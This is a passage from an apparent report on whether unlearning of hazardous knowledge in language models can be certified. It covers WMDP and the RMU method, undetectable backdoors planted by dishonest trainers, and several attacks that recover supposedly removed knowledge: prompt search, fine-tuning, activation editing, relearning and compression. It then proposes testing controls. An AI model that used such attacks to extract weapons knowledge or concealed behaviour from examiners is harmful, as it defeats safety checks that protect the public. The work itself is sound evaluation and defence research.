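A developer might also hide something on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give certain kinds of network a hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that such behaviours can also be undetectable in a large class of deep networks whose design meets certain conditions.

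These results rule out a universal examiner who could take any model from any supplier and guarantee that it hides nothing. They don't show that inspecting weights is pointless, or that honest unlearning leaves traces no one can find. They concern a trainer who sets out to deceive, and the proofs that allow for full access to the weights cover particular kinds of network, which don't include language models as companies normally build them. The hidden behaviour is also a way to manipulate a network's outputs, which is different from a fact left over after unlearning.

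How much this matters therefore depends on who made the model. A weapons laboratory that has tried to remove designs from its own model has no motive to hide them from its examiners, so a thorough search that finds nothing is useful evidence. A regulator examining a company's model can't assume good faith and would need to know how the company made the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training itself as a partial remedy, but they warn that this is much harder when the supplier provides expertise as well as computing power.

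### The same weights can have different histories

Even genuine weights may not show what data went into them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the same weights can arise with or without a given piece of data. Training usually adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which averages the changes calculated from a small batch of examples. If the changes to a weight are +3 and +1 in one batch, and +4 and 0 in another, both batches raise it by 2, and nobody could tell from the new weight which batch produced it.

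Suppose the village asks a company to remove a page of the ledger from its model. The company could search for batches without that page that would have produced almost the same training steps. It could then leave the model unchanged and truthfully say that someone could have trained it without the page. Thudi and colleagues proved that such batches exist under realistic assumptions about the data, and found some for standard models and datasets. An inspector has to accept a near match, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware.

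A training log doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the company could put the substitute batches in the log too. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an outsider can audit only whether the company ran a particular unlearning procedure, and must examine the procedure itself to do so.

This is a serious objection to a certificate that particular *data* is absent, and the weights alone can't support such a certificate. It matters less for a certificate that *knowledge* is absent, because an examiner can test what a model reveals without knowing which documents the developer used.

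### What remains provable

A certifier can still prove claims that are bounded, conditional or historical. A bounded claim fixes the prompts, the length of the answers and the checker. For example, the claim could be that, for each of 500 listed questions, the string "43 pounds" has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the first 16 tokens of the answer. The method of Wadhwa and colleagues can in principle prove this, but the proof would not cover other questions or answers that give the weight in kilograms.

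A conditional claim depends on an assumption that someone has to check separately. For example, if a developer correctly applies the certified removal method described earlier to a model of the right type, the theorem limits how far the result can differ from a retrained model. Thudi and colleagues note that someone must still verify that the developer used that method.

A historical claim is about what happened during training, for example that the developer used only a specified set of files. The weights can't prove such a claim afterwards, but records made during training might, if an outsider has good reason to trust them.

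None of these would prove the marrow certificate's central promise, that an engineer with the weights, £10,000 and a month will do hardly better than with the reference model. Whether that promise holds depends on what engineers can think of to try. The Records Board would have to hire engineers to attack the model, then use statistics to judge how strongly their failure supports the promise.

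## Why do hazardous-knowledge benchmarks fall short?

Hiring engineers to attack a model is slow and expensive, so unlearning researchers usually report a benchmark score instead. For dangerous knowledge, the usual benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to compare methods of removing it. WMDP is old for this field, and newer tests have exposed several of its weaknesses, but researchers still rely on it. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) evaluates a new unlearning method partly by its WMDP scores.

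Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, warn against treating a low score as proof that a model is safe to publish, because the benchmark alone could give a false sense of safety after unlearning.

### What WMDP measures

WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The first release had 4,157, according to the Center for AI Safety's web announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, so both totals are in use. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They first worked out the stages of an attack, such as obtaining materials or finding a flaw in a program, then wrote questions that an attacker might face at each stage.

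The questions had to be safe to publish, because a list of exactly what someone needs to know to make a bioweapon would help people make one. The experts therefore wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. The team removed any question the experts flagged as possibly sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and the team took legal advice on whether publication would break US export controls.

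Li and colleagues published an unlearning method with the benchmark, called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU trains the model so that, for each token, one layer computes useless numbers when the text is hazardous and its normal numbers when the text is ordinary. Training reduces this total:

average of ‖*h*(hazardous token) − *c* × *u*‖² + α × average of ‖*h*(ordinary token) − *h*₀(ordinary token)‖²

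- *h* is the list of numbers that the chosen layer computes in the model under treatment, and *h*₀ is the list it computed in the original model.
- *u* is a list of random numbers, drawn once at the start, and *c* sets how large they are.
- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists.
- α sets how much weight the second aim gets.

The first average falls as hazardous text comes to produce the same random list regardless of its content, which leaves later layers with no information about the text. The second falls as ordinary text, here from Wikipedia, produces the same lists it did originally.

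The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing gives 25 per cent on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

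This was a large improvement over three earlier methods, which left Zephyr's biology score at 43.8 or higher and lowered its MMLU score by between 7 and 17 points. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

### Proxies for the secret

A WMDP-style test of whether a model knows the marrow's weight would avoid asking for the weight itself. It might ask who judged the 1911 show or which variety of marrow won. A model could get all of these questions wrong and still contain the weight, 43.

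Li and colleagues checked whether their public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. Before and after applying RMU to Zephyr, they tested it on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions both times. This is useful evidence that unlearning the knowledge covered by the public questions also removes the more sensitive knowledge. However, the withheld questions came from the same writing effort as the public ones, and the check covered one small model and one subject. It gives little reason to expect the same result for a classified measurement, which may have no closely related published work.

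WMDP also has no questions on nuclear weapons. Li and colleagues mention that the White House had called for research on whether AI could help people develop weapons, including nuclear and radiological ones, but they do not explain why they left those two out. A public set would have been difficult to write anyway, because the people who know which questions matter have a duty not to discuss them.

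"The WMDP Benchmark" comes closest to the classified-data case in a side experiment that used RMU to remove physics from Zephyr. The model's score on school and college physics fell from 38.8 to 27.0 per cent, and its score on mathematics, which was meant to be kept, fell from 34.6 to 29.2 per cent. A weapons laboratory is unlikely to want a model with no physics, so a WMDP score, high or low, is close to irrelevant for classified data.

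### What a score near 25 per cent means

A program scores a model by reading the probability that the model gives to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and counting the most probable letter as the answer. Suppose the question is about the marrow's weight and the options are 31, 37, 43 and 48 pounds. On questions like this, a model that has lost the fact will do no better than chance, but neither will a model that still has the fact and has stopped connecting it to the right letter.

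The second case seems to be common. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended WMDP with attacks and with safe questions on neighbouring topics to make WMDP++. In one experiment, they put sample questions and answers before each of 100 safe biology questions. The original model, Llama-3-8B, got all 100 right. After unlearning by any of four methods, it got exactly 25 right. A model guessing at random would get exactly 25 less than one time in ten, so it is unlikely that all four unlearned models would. More likely, each one gave the same letter for every question, which would score 25 if the right answers were spread evenly among the letters.

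An automated attack showed that two models with almost the same WMDP score had lost very different amounts of knowledge. Llama-3-8B's score on the original biology questions fell from 69.1 per cent to 25.0 after RMU and to 26.1 after another method, SimNPO. Diamant and colleagues then used the models' weights to search for text that would make them answer correctly. This attack raised the RMU model's score to only 28.1 per cent, but raised the SimNPO model's to 60.1.

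Two other attacks, which only required conversing with the model, left the SimNPO model at 24.7 per cent. Whether the model passes therefore depends on whether the attacker has the weights. In their threat model, Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who can send questions and read the answers and their probabilities, but cannot see inside the model. They excluded people who download the weights and train the model further, and in their own experiment such training undid RMU. A developer who cites a WMDP score when publishing weights is using it outside the conditions its makers set.

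Li and colleagues had a particular attacker in mind, but WMDP sets no limit on that attacker's skill, money or time. Besides reporting the multiple-choice score, they trained simple probes on the model's internal numbers, which did only slightly better than chance, and ran an automated attack on two questions, one from each subject. The attack broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500 steps. Two questions are a very small sample, and Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative. They also acknowledge that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

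Zephyr's score of 31.2 per cent after RMU is also above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It answered about 397 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, compared with about 318 expected by chance. If a model answers each question either from correct knowledge or by guessing evenly among the four options, Zephyr answered about 657 from knowledge before unlearning and about 105 after it. The true figure may be lower, because a model can work out the right option in some WMDP questions without knowledge of the subject, a flaw that researchers who trained models on filtered data later had to fix.

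WMDP provides no way to decide whether those 105 answers matter. All questions count equally, although 271 of the cybersecurity questions cover background knowledge and 127 of the chemistry questions cover general knowledge. A model could forget the answers to all of these and still know the few facts that an attacker most needs. The benchmark also has no pass mark. Li and colleagues suggest that a model scoring above some threshold could be tested more thoroughly by human experts, but they don't propose a figure.

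### Tuning a model to the test

Anyone can download the WMDP questions, so a developer could train a model to get those particular questions wrong. RMU does not train on the questions, but its forget set for biology includes the research papers the experts used to write them.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tested how much the choice of forget set matters. They applied RMU to Llama-3-8B with different sets, including WMDP's own, a synthetic textbook that a language model wrote from only the name of the subject, and a list of key facts that the same model produced from a keyword. The untreated model scored 71.0 per cent on the biology questions. After treatment, it scored 27.8 per cent with WMDP's set, 49.2 with the textbook and 71.2 with the keyword list. In all three cases it scored 59.7 per cent on MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

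The gap between 27.8 and 49.2 may exist because the textbook covers biosecurity less thoroughly than the experts' papers do. Or the two may remove similar amounts of knowledge, with the papers removing more of what happens to be on the test. The results don't show which explanation is right, and with another model, Mistral-7B, the textbook and WMDP's set both gave a score of 30.9 per cent. The second explanation, if true, is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model, because the score would overstate how much of the subject the model has lost.

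Researchers also tune their methods to the test in a less obvious way, by using its scores to choose an unlearning method's settings, such as how strongly to weigh forgetting against retaining. Zhu and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and kept the three that best balanced a low WMDP score with good general ability. Diamant and colleagues chose theirs in much the same way. This is reasonable for comparing methods, since each gets the same help. It would be unacceptable in a certification test, because developers could take the test repeatedly and submit only their best result.

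A weapons laboratory could avoid both problems by splitting its secret archive. Engineers would use one part as the forget set, and examiners would write questions from the other, which the engineers would never see. This would work for knowledge that appears in many documents, such as a design method, but not for a result that appears in only one, since that result could be in the forget set or the exam but not both.

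### Damage to safe knowledge

Unlearning can also remove too much, which matters to certifiers as well as developers because it affects how much a low score proves. If a model fails on everything closely related to the target knowledge, its failure on the target may only mean that it breaks down whenever the topic comes up.

MMLU is a poor way to detect such damage because few of its questions cover topics close to the targeted knowledge. Li and colleagues saw signs of damage in the MMLU subjects that are close. After RMU, Zephyr's score fell only from 68.1 to 63.2 per cent on college biology, but from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent on virology. Yi-34B's score on computer security fell from 84 to 46 per cent.

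Diamant and colleagues measured the damage more directly. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write 100 biology and 100 cybersecurity questions, all safe and expert-level, on topics close to WMDP's. The biology topics include how a virus is built, how it evolved and how doctors detect it. After RMU, Zephyr lost about one point on MMLU, but its score on the biology questions fell from 98 per cent to 47. After a different unlearning method, Llama-3-8B lost 6 points on MMLU and 59 on the cybersecurity questions.

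A drop from 98 to 47 is far too large to be chance, even with only 100 questions. The quality of the questions is a bigger concern, because only language models checked the biology set, while a human expert checked the cybersecurity set. Some of the biology questions may be wrong or closer to the hazardous material than they look.

RMU resisted the attack best on Llama-3-8B, but the model then scored 26 per cent on the safe biology questions, and its MMLU score fell from 60.1 to 40.2. The attack may have failed to recover the hazardous biology because the model could use little of its biology knowledge, hazardous or safe.

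Unlearning can damage a model's knowledge of topics with no obvious link to the target. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not after it. They made one set of questions from keywords in the forget set. If a hazardous passage mentioned mixing two chemicals, for example, a safe question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. For a second set, they trained another language model to write questions, and rewarded it most when a valid question made the unlearned model produce gibberish.

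An AI judge gave the lowest possible mark to the unlearned models' answers on 75.2 per cent of the keyword questions and 98.7 per cent of the others. Ko and colleagues selected the other questions for making the model fail, by keeping only those with the highest reward. The 98.7 per cent figure therefore shows that a search can find plenty of gaps, but an ordinary user would run into them much less often. The keyword figure is a better guide to ordinary use, since nobody chose those questions by looking at the unlearned model's answers.

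Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the gaps by adding the lost material to the retain set and repeating the unlearning. New gaps appeared elsewhere, and the repairs made it harder to keep the harmful material out. In certification, a fixed list of safe questions would therefore give developers a reason to protect the items on it, just as a fixed list of hazardous questions gives them a reason to remove those items and little else.

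Other benchmarks have widened what researchers measure without closing this gap. TOFU (2024) consists of facts about invented authors, so researchers can easily train a reference model that never saw those facts, which is almost impossible for real biology. MUSE (2024) uses news articles and books to test whether a model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data, and how well the model copes with large or repeated removals. Neither was designed around weapons knowledge. Thaker and colleagues (2025), cited by Diamant and colleagues, concluded that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress because they often miss the overlap between what a model should forget and what it should keep. The BLUR benchmark partly addresses this by putting a question about each into the same prompt.

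### A model that remembers when compressed

Developers often compress a model before releasing it so that it needs less memory and runs faster. A common method cuts each weight from the usual 16 bits to 4, which leaves only 16 possible values, and rounds the weight to the nearest one. If two neighbouring values are 0.10 and 0.12, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.1030 to 0.1031, the old and new weights both round to 0.10 and the change disappears.

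Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that most unlearning consists of changes this small. Across the methods they tested, the typical change to a weight was between 47 and 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between neighbouring values. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.3 per cent on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning. Gradient ascent, a simple method that trains the model to predict the forget set badly, lowered the score to 26.0 per cent, and compressing the model then raised it to 31.0 per cent.

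That example is less alarming than it sounds, because gradient ascent had already ruined the model, which scored 23.5 per cent on MMLU. A result for another model, Qwen-3-8B, is more worrying. One unlearning method cut its cybersecurity score from 53.7 to 33.3 per cent but lowered its MMLU score only slightly, from 74.1 to 71.5. Compression then restored 11 points of the cybersecurity score, more than half of what unlearning had removed.

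Several combinations of model and method showed no rise in score after compression, and a few scores fell. Rounding can't have erased every change either, or the Llama model's score would have returned to 76.3 per cent. Some weights were presumably so close to the boundary between two rounded values that even a tiny change made them round differently. As a remedy, Sadhu and colleagues propose a method that makes larger changes to a small part of the network. With this method, the Llama model scored 43.0 per cent on the biology test before compression and 39.0 after, so the removal survived, though a good deal of knowledge evidently remained.

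A certificate covers one exact set of weights, so a compressed model needs its own certificate. If the developer publishes the uncompressed weights, the certifier should also test compressed versions, because anyone can make one with free software and no knowledge of the secret.

### What the benchmark is good for

WMDP does its intended job well. Before 2024, tests of hazardous knowledge were mostly private and experts ran them by hand, so researchers at different institutions had no common way to compare methods. With WMDP, anyone can score a model automatically without handling dangerous material. RMU and most of the work criticising RMU depend on such a test.

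A benchmark can also show that unlearning has failed. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B still scored 71.2 per cent after unlearning with the keyword list, which was enough to show that the method had failed without an expert attack. A certifier could use a benchmark as a first test, and avoid attacking models that plainly still have the knowledge. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan, as Li and colleagues point out, but it does show that the developer should not yet be asking for a certificate.

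A weapons laboratory could have staff with security clearances write a secret benchmark in the same multiple-choice format. This would cover the missing subject, avoid the problem of public questions, and let examiners ask about the secrets themselves. But each question would include the right answer among its options, which could help a model that lacks the knowledge pick it out, and a low score would still show only that the model had failed at one kind of question. The table lists what else a certificate would need.

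| | What WMDP reports | What a certificate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Public questions close to dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | The specific knowledge, in a classified annex if necessary |
| Method | One multiple-choice answer to each question | The attempts that a capable attacker would make |
| Attacker | Someone who can only question the model, with no stated budget | Stated access, skill, money and time |
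| Comparison | The same model before unlearning, and the 25 per cent that guessing gives | A reference model that never had the knowledge |
| Result | Average accuracy | An upper limit on leakage, with a stated confidence |
| Pass mark | None | A threshold that reflects the harm from a leak |
| Side effects | General knowledge and fluency, from separate tests | Safe knowledge close to the target |
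| Version | Whichever file the researchers tested, often uncompressed | The exact file that people will use |
| Responsibility | Nobody signs | A named body signs and answers for mistakes |

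## What kind of red-teaming would count as evidence?

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to extract knowledge that a model is supposed to lack. Their failure supports a certificate only to the extent that they would probably have succeeded if the model had the knowledge. A successful attack can also be ambiguous, because the testers may have introduced the knowledge themselves. Published experiments on unlearned models show both problems.

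### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

If a standard named twenty attacks and passed any model that resisted them all, every laboratory would run the same tests and the results would be easy to compare. But a developer could train a model to resist those twenty. An attack may also fail against a particular model for a reason that a real attacker would soon notice and work around.

Li and colleagues, who published the unlearning method RMU with WMDP, reported that an automated search for text to unlock the model's answers failed. The random activity that RMU produces on hazardous topics had disrupted the search as well as the model. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied a redesigned search to Zephyr after RMU, this time to stop the model from recognising the topic. Zephyr's score on the biology questions rose from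 29.9 per cent to 53.9 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning.

They also tried other attacks, and repeated them on two more versions of Zephyr. One had been trained with a different unlearning method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), and the other had only been trained to refuse dangerous questions. The table gives the percentage of biology questions that each version answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

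| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from internal activity | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Redesigned text search | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Training on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Cancelling a pattern in internal activity | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

No single attack was the strongest against all three. The RMU model would have passed a test that included only the original text search and the reading of internal activity, although another attack restored everything it had lost. In the worst case, RMU held up less well than refusal training, which doesn't try to remove knowledge. Ren and colleagues class RMU as a method meant to suppress knowledge and NPO as one meant to remove it. NPO resisted better, but it lowered the model's score on the general-knowledge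 test MMLU by 6 points, compared with 1 point for RMU.

The five training examples in the table came from the forget set, so they contained some of the hazardous material. Łucki and colleagues also trained the RMU model on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes that material, and the model reached 61.6 per cent. This result is stronger evidence that the knowledge stayed in the weights, because the testers supplied almost none of it.

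In adaptive red-teaming, the testers, who may be people or programs, change their approach in response to how the model behaves. They study how the unlearning works, form a theory of how it might be hiding knowledge, and design an attack to match. A fixed list of known attacks is still useful as a first stage, because a certifier can reject a model that fails one of them without the work of designing a new attack. But the value of adaptive testing depends on the testers' skill, so the certifier has to measure that too.

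### Three levels of access

The attacks worth trying depend on what a real attacker could do with the model:

- With questions only, the attacker can send text and read the answers, as on a company's website.
- With a fine-tuning service, the attacker can also upload text, have the company train a private copy of the model on it, and question that copy. The weights stay with the company.
- With the full weights, the attacker can do all of this unsupervised, and can also alter the model's internal activity or delete parts of the network.

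A model whose weights are public must withstand attackers who have the full weights. The same standard applies to a model that a weapons laboratory wants to move to a less secure network, because a single theft there would give the thief the full weights. A weaker certificate is enough for a model that people can reach only through a company's website, but it would become invalid if the weights leaked.

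A fine-tuning service may not be much safer than publishing a model, even though the company can inspect what customers upload. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used several methods to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two models, then trained the models a little on general paragraphs based on public articles. The paragraphs were related to the hazardous questions but did not answer them, so a company screening uploads for dangerous text would have found ordinary writing about subjects such as influenza. An AI judge scored the models' written answers to 70 questions, each out of 10. In one case, the average was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after the extra training, close to the original model's score.

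Hu and colleagues attribute this to associations that unlearning leaves in place. They trained a model on lists of common names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then used unlearning to suppress both names. Next, they trained it on text that ended with "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". The model produced the pair again in every trial if the original lists had repeated it seven times, but never if it had appeared only once. An isolated fact may therefore be harder to recover than one with many links to public knowledge, such as a step in a well-studied field of biology.

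### Training on some facts to recover others

Training a model on the missing knowledge may simply teach it that knowledge, while training it on unrelated text may be too weak an attack. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a strong attack that avoids training the model on the answers.

Suppose Nether Wickle had asked for the weights of the winning marrows from a hundred shows to be removed from the model, not only the weight of the 1911 winner. Testers choose eighty of the shows at random, train the model on those winners' weights, and ask it about the other twenty. Those twenty can't be worked out from the eighty, so if the model now gets most of them right, they must still have been in the model after the removal.

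Training on eighty of the hundred weights can bring back the other twenty because unlearning often gives a model a general tendency to answer badly on a topic. The engineer applied the same unlearning to all hundred, so reversing the tendency for some tends to reverse it for the rest. If the model no longer held the twenty, training on the eighty would not bring them back.

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if the answer had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, a model's weights after training would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the date if the final weights carry no sign of which year was the right one, or in symbols:

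I(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Here *θ* is the trained weights, *U* is the unlearning method, and *Y* is the answer, treated as something that could have turned out differently. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. Nobody can calculate it for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use the score on the held-back facts as an indirect measure.

They tested Llama 3 8B on dates of twentieth-century events, on general knowledge, and on WMDP questions from which they had removed overlapping items. For each subject they trained on 628 facts and held back 157. The three unlearning methods were RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers. They report a recovery rate:

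recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on held-back facts after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

The rate was at least 88 per cent for every method on everything the model had learned in its original training. Retraining restored most of the forgotten dates even when RMU was made strong enough to cut accuracy on the *retained* questions to 25 per cent.

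A standard should adjust the formula, because it counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scores 80 per cent, a model with none of the knowledge left would score 25 per cent by guessing, and its recovery rate would be 31 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 70 per cent, which is 83 per cent of the way from guessing to the original score and so still most of the knowledge.

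The design also needs a check that the training facts don't reveal the held-back ones. In Nether Wickle they would reveal a little, because a model that had never heard of the show would learn from eighty winners that the weights run from 30 to 49 pounds. Deeb and Roger ran this check with invented people and random birth years. They took a model that had never seen these birthdays, trained it on some, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2 per cent, only 6 points above guessing, so the training had taught it very little about the rest. They could not run this check for real history or biology, because no comparable model lacks the facts, but a few points gained this way could not explain such high recovery.

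Withstanding this attack does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some facts would not recover others. The attack also needs many independent facts, so it can't easily test for a skill such as programming. It would also be difficult to apply to a weapon design, because an engineer who knows most of the dimensions can often calculate the rest.

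### Newer methods are harder to undo

Comparing a model with one that never had the knowledge can reveal retained knowledge that no conversation would. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned far faster, evidently because it had kept much of its Korean.

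The remedy was to train a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the outputs instead. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. Another version uses less computing. It partly scrambles the old weights, then repairs the model by the same kind of copying. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. The main experiments used models with about 100 million weights, and for a frontier model even 60 per cent of the original training would be very expensive.

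*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, a 2025 paper, reports progress with a method that uses fewer resources. Accuracy on the removed material stayed below 40 per cent after five rounds of relearning, compared with about 50 per cent for most rival methods and 35 per cent for guessing.

The largest improvement comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They found that most unlearning changes the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which many texts share, and that a little training on related text quickly restores these patterns. Their method changes weaker patterns that are more specific to individual texts. They used Deeb and Roger's attack on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 57.6 per cent on the cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered the score to 28.7, but the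 attack raised it to 54.6. The best version of the new method lowered it to 25.9, and the attack raised it only to 31.6. On biology the attack raised the score from 22.8 to 26.4, and in both cases MMLU fell by less than a point.

So a little training no longer undoes every unlearning method. But Xiao and colleagues developed their method more than a year after this attack became public, and they leave hostile prompts and compression, where an adaptive team would start, mostly to future work. It is also unclear whether the final 31.6 per cent is a remnant of the original knowledge or what any model gains from practising on similar questions, as in the birthday experiment.

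### When the tester supplies the answers

A red-teaming test can supply the very knowledge it is meant to detect, making a model that lacks the knowledge appear to have it. This is called information injection. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that several well-known attacks may have had this fault, including the redesigned text search of Łucki and colleagues.

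Their argument begins by counting bits. A yes-or-no choice takes one bit, so naming one option out of four takes two. The text search raised the RMU model's accuracy to nearly 55 per cent on about 1,300 questions. Recording the right option for 55 per cent of them would take 1,300 × 0.55 × 2, or about 1,430 bits. The search places 100 extra tokens in front of each question and picks each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so each token carries about 15 bits. The added text can therefore hold about 1,500 bits, enough for every answer that the attack seemed to recover.

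The count shows only that the text could have held the answers. Łucki and colleagues ran their search on six questions, so it could not have copied the answers to the other 1,267 from those. But the search also used the original model's internal activity as a guide, and some information might have entered the text that way.

Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them. Using this model and seven of the questions, they searched for text that would bring out the right answers. When they put that text before the questions and gave them to the original model, which had not been trained on the answers, its score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

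They conclude that the text had carried knowledge into the model. It may instead have helped the model use knowledge of biology it already had, since 39.9 per cent is well above guessing. Under either explanation, the rise didn't come from releasing suppressed knowledge, because nobody had unlearned anything from this model. A tester who sees a similar rise of 14 points in an unlearned model therefore can't assume that it reflects knowledge that unlearning had hidden.

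Training can also raise a model's score on questions about facts it never learned. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark of questions about invented authors existed, and trained it on some of those questions. The model then did significantly better on held-back questions that should have been unrelated. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to accidental patterns in the benchmark.

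The result of an attack can also depend on how the tester asks for the answer. After the text search, the RMU model chose the right letter for 53.9 per cent of the biology questions, but when it had to write the answer out, it was right for only 26.3 per cent. Someone who wants to misuse the model doesn't have four options to choose from. But a certifier shouldn't ignore the higher figure, because if the model is using knowledge to choose, a better attack might get it to write the answer.

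Feng and colleagues propose two principles. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible, and they recommend that testers disclose an "injection budget". The second, downstream task awareness, is that testers should question the model in the ways that future users will, including with open-ended questions. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting the results for each question format side by side.

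### Controls for a standard

The first safeguard against information injection is to run the same attack on a reference model that never had the target knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model scores 60 per cent on four-option questions after an attack, which is 35 points above chance. If the reference model scores 35 per cent after the same attack, 10 of those points could come from what the testers taught, from practice with the format, or from reasoning that doesn't need the target knowledge. The other 25 may reflect hidden knowledge. If the reference model scores 58 per cent, only 2 points are left to explain.

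A 25-point lead over the comparison model most likely means that the unlearned model has hidden knowledge, but it might simply be more capable. Testers can check by giving both models questions on an unrelated subject. If the unlearned model is 20 points ahead there too, the 25-point lead is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

A weapons laboratory may already have a good reference model, the copy the company supplied before the classified training. For hazardous biology learned from public text, a developer would have to train a second model on filtered data, probably a smaller one. Testers must also give the reference model as many tries as the model being tested. Deeb and Roger used the best score from several training runs, which is reasonable for an attacker, but the best of many scores is partly luck.

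A score well below the reference model's is also a bad sign. In *Erase or Hide?*, a 2025 paper, researchers tried to read the answers to two-option questions from a model's internal activity after unlearning. They were right only about 20 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Anyone who noticed this could reverse each answer and be right about 80 per cent of the time.

A certifier needs positive controls, which are models with deliberately planted knowledge, because a reference model can't show whether the testers are any good. Suppose the certifier gives the testers twenty models without telling them that ten contain planted facts an engineer has tried to suppress. If the testers find the facts in only six of the ten, they would often miss hidden knowledge in a real model too. If they also report finding facts in three of the ten clean models, their positive results are doubtful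 as well.

The certifier has to be sure that the suppressed facts are still in the model. Deeb and Roger ensured this by training only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays, then applying unlearning only to the second half. The birthdays had to remain in the first half, even though the model's accuracy on them had fallen from 98 per cent to 35 per cent. Their attack brought accuracy back to 83 per cent.

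But planted facts can behave differently from ordinary ones. When Deeb and Roger added birthdays in a late round of training and allowed unlearning to change the whole network, two of the three methods brought the recovery rate below 35 per cent, close to chance. The same methods had failed on facts from the original training. A certifier should therefore plant the facts early, among the ordinary training text, or the controls will be poor evidence about the knowledge that matters.

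The testers also need a declared budget that covers their skill, time, money, computing and starting information. It should be at least as large as the budget of the attacker named in the certificate. The people who design the attack should not see the held-back answers, so somebody else has to do the scoring.

A stopping rule fixed before testing begins prevents a hurried developer from ending the tests after a week without a successful attack, and a critic from continuing until an attack succeeds by luck. The rule might require testers to use the whole budget unless they break the model sooner, and to continue for a set period if a new attack is still raising the score near the end. If the developer repairs a failed model and resubmits it, the testers need new held-back facts, because the repair may have been fitted to the old ones. Statistical analysis is needed to determine how much confidence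 a failed search justifies.

### What developers do in practice

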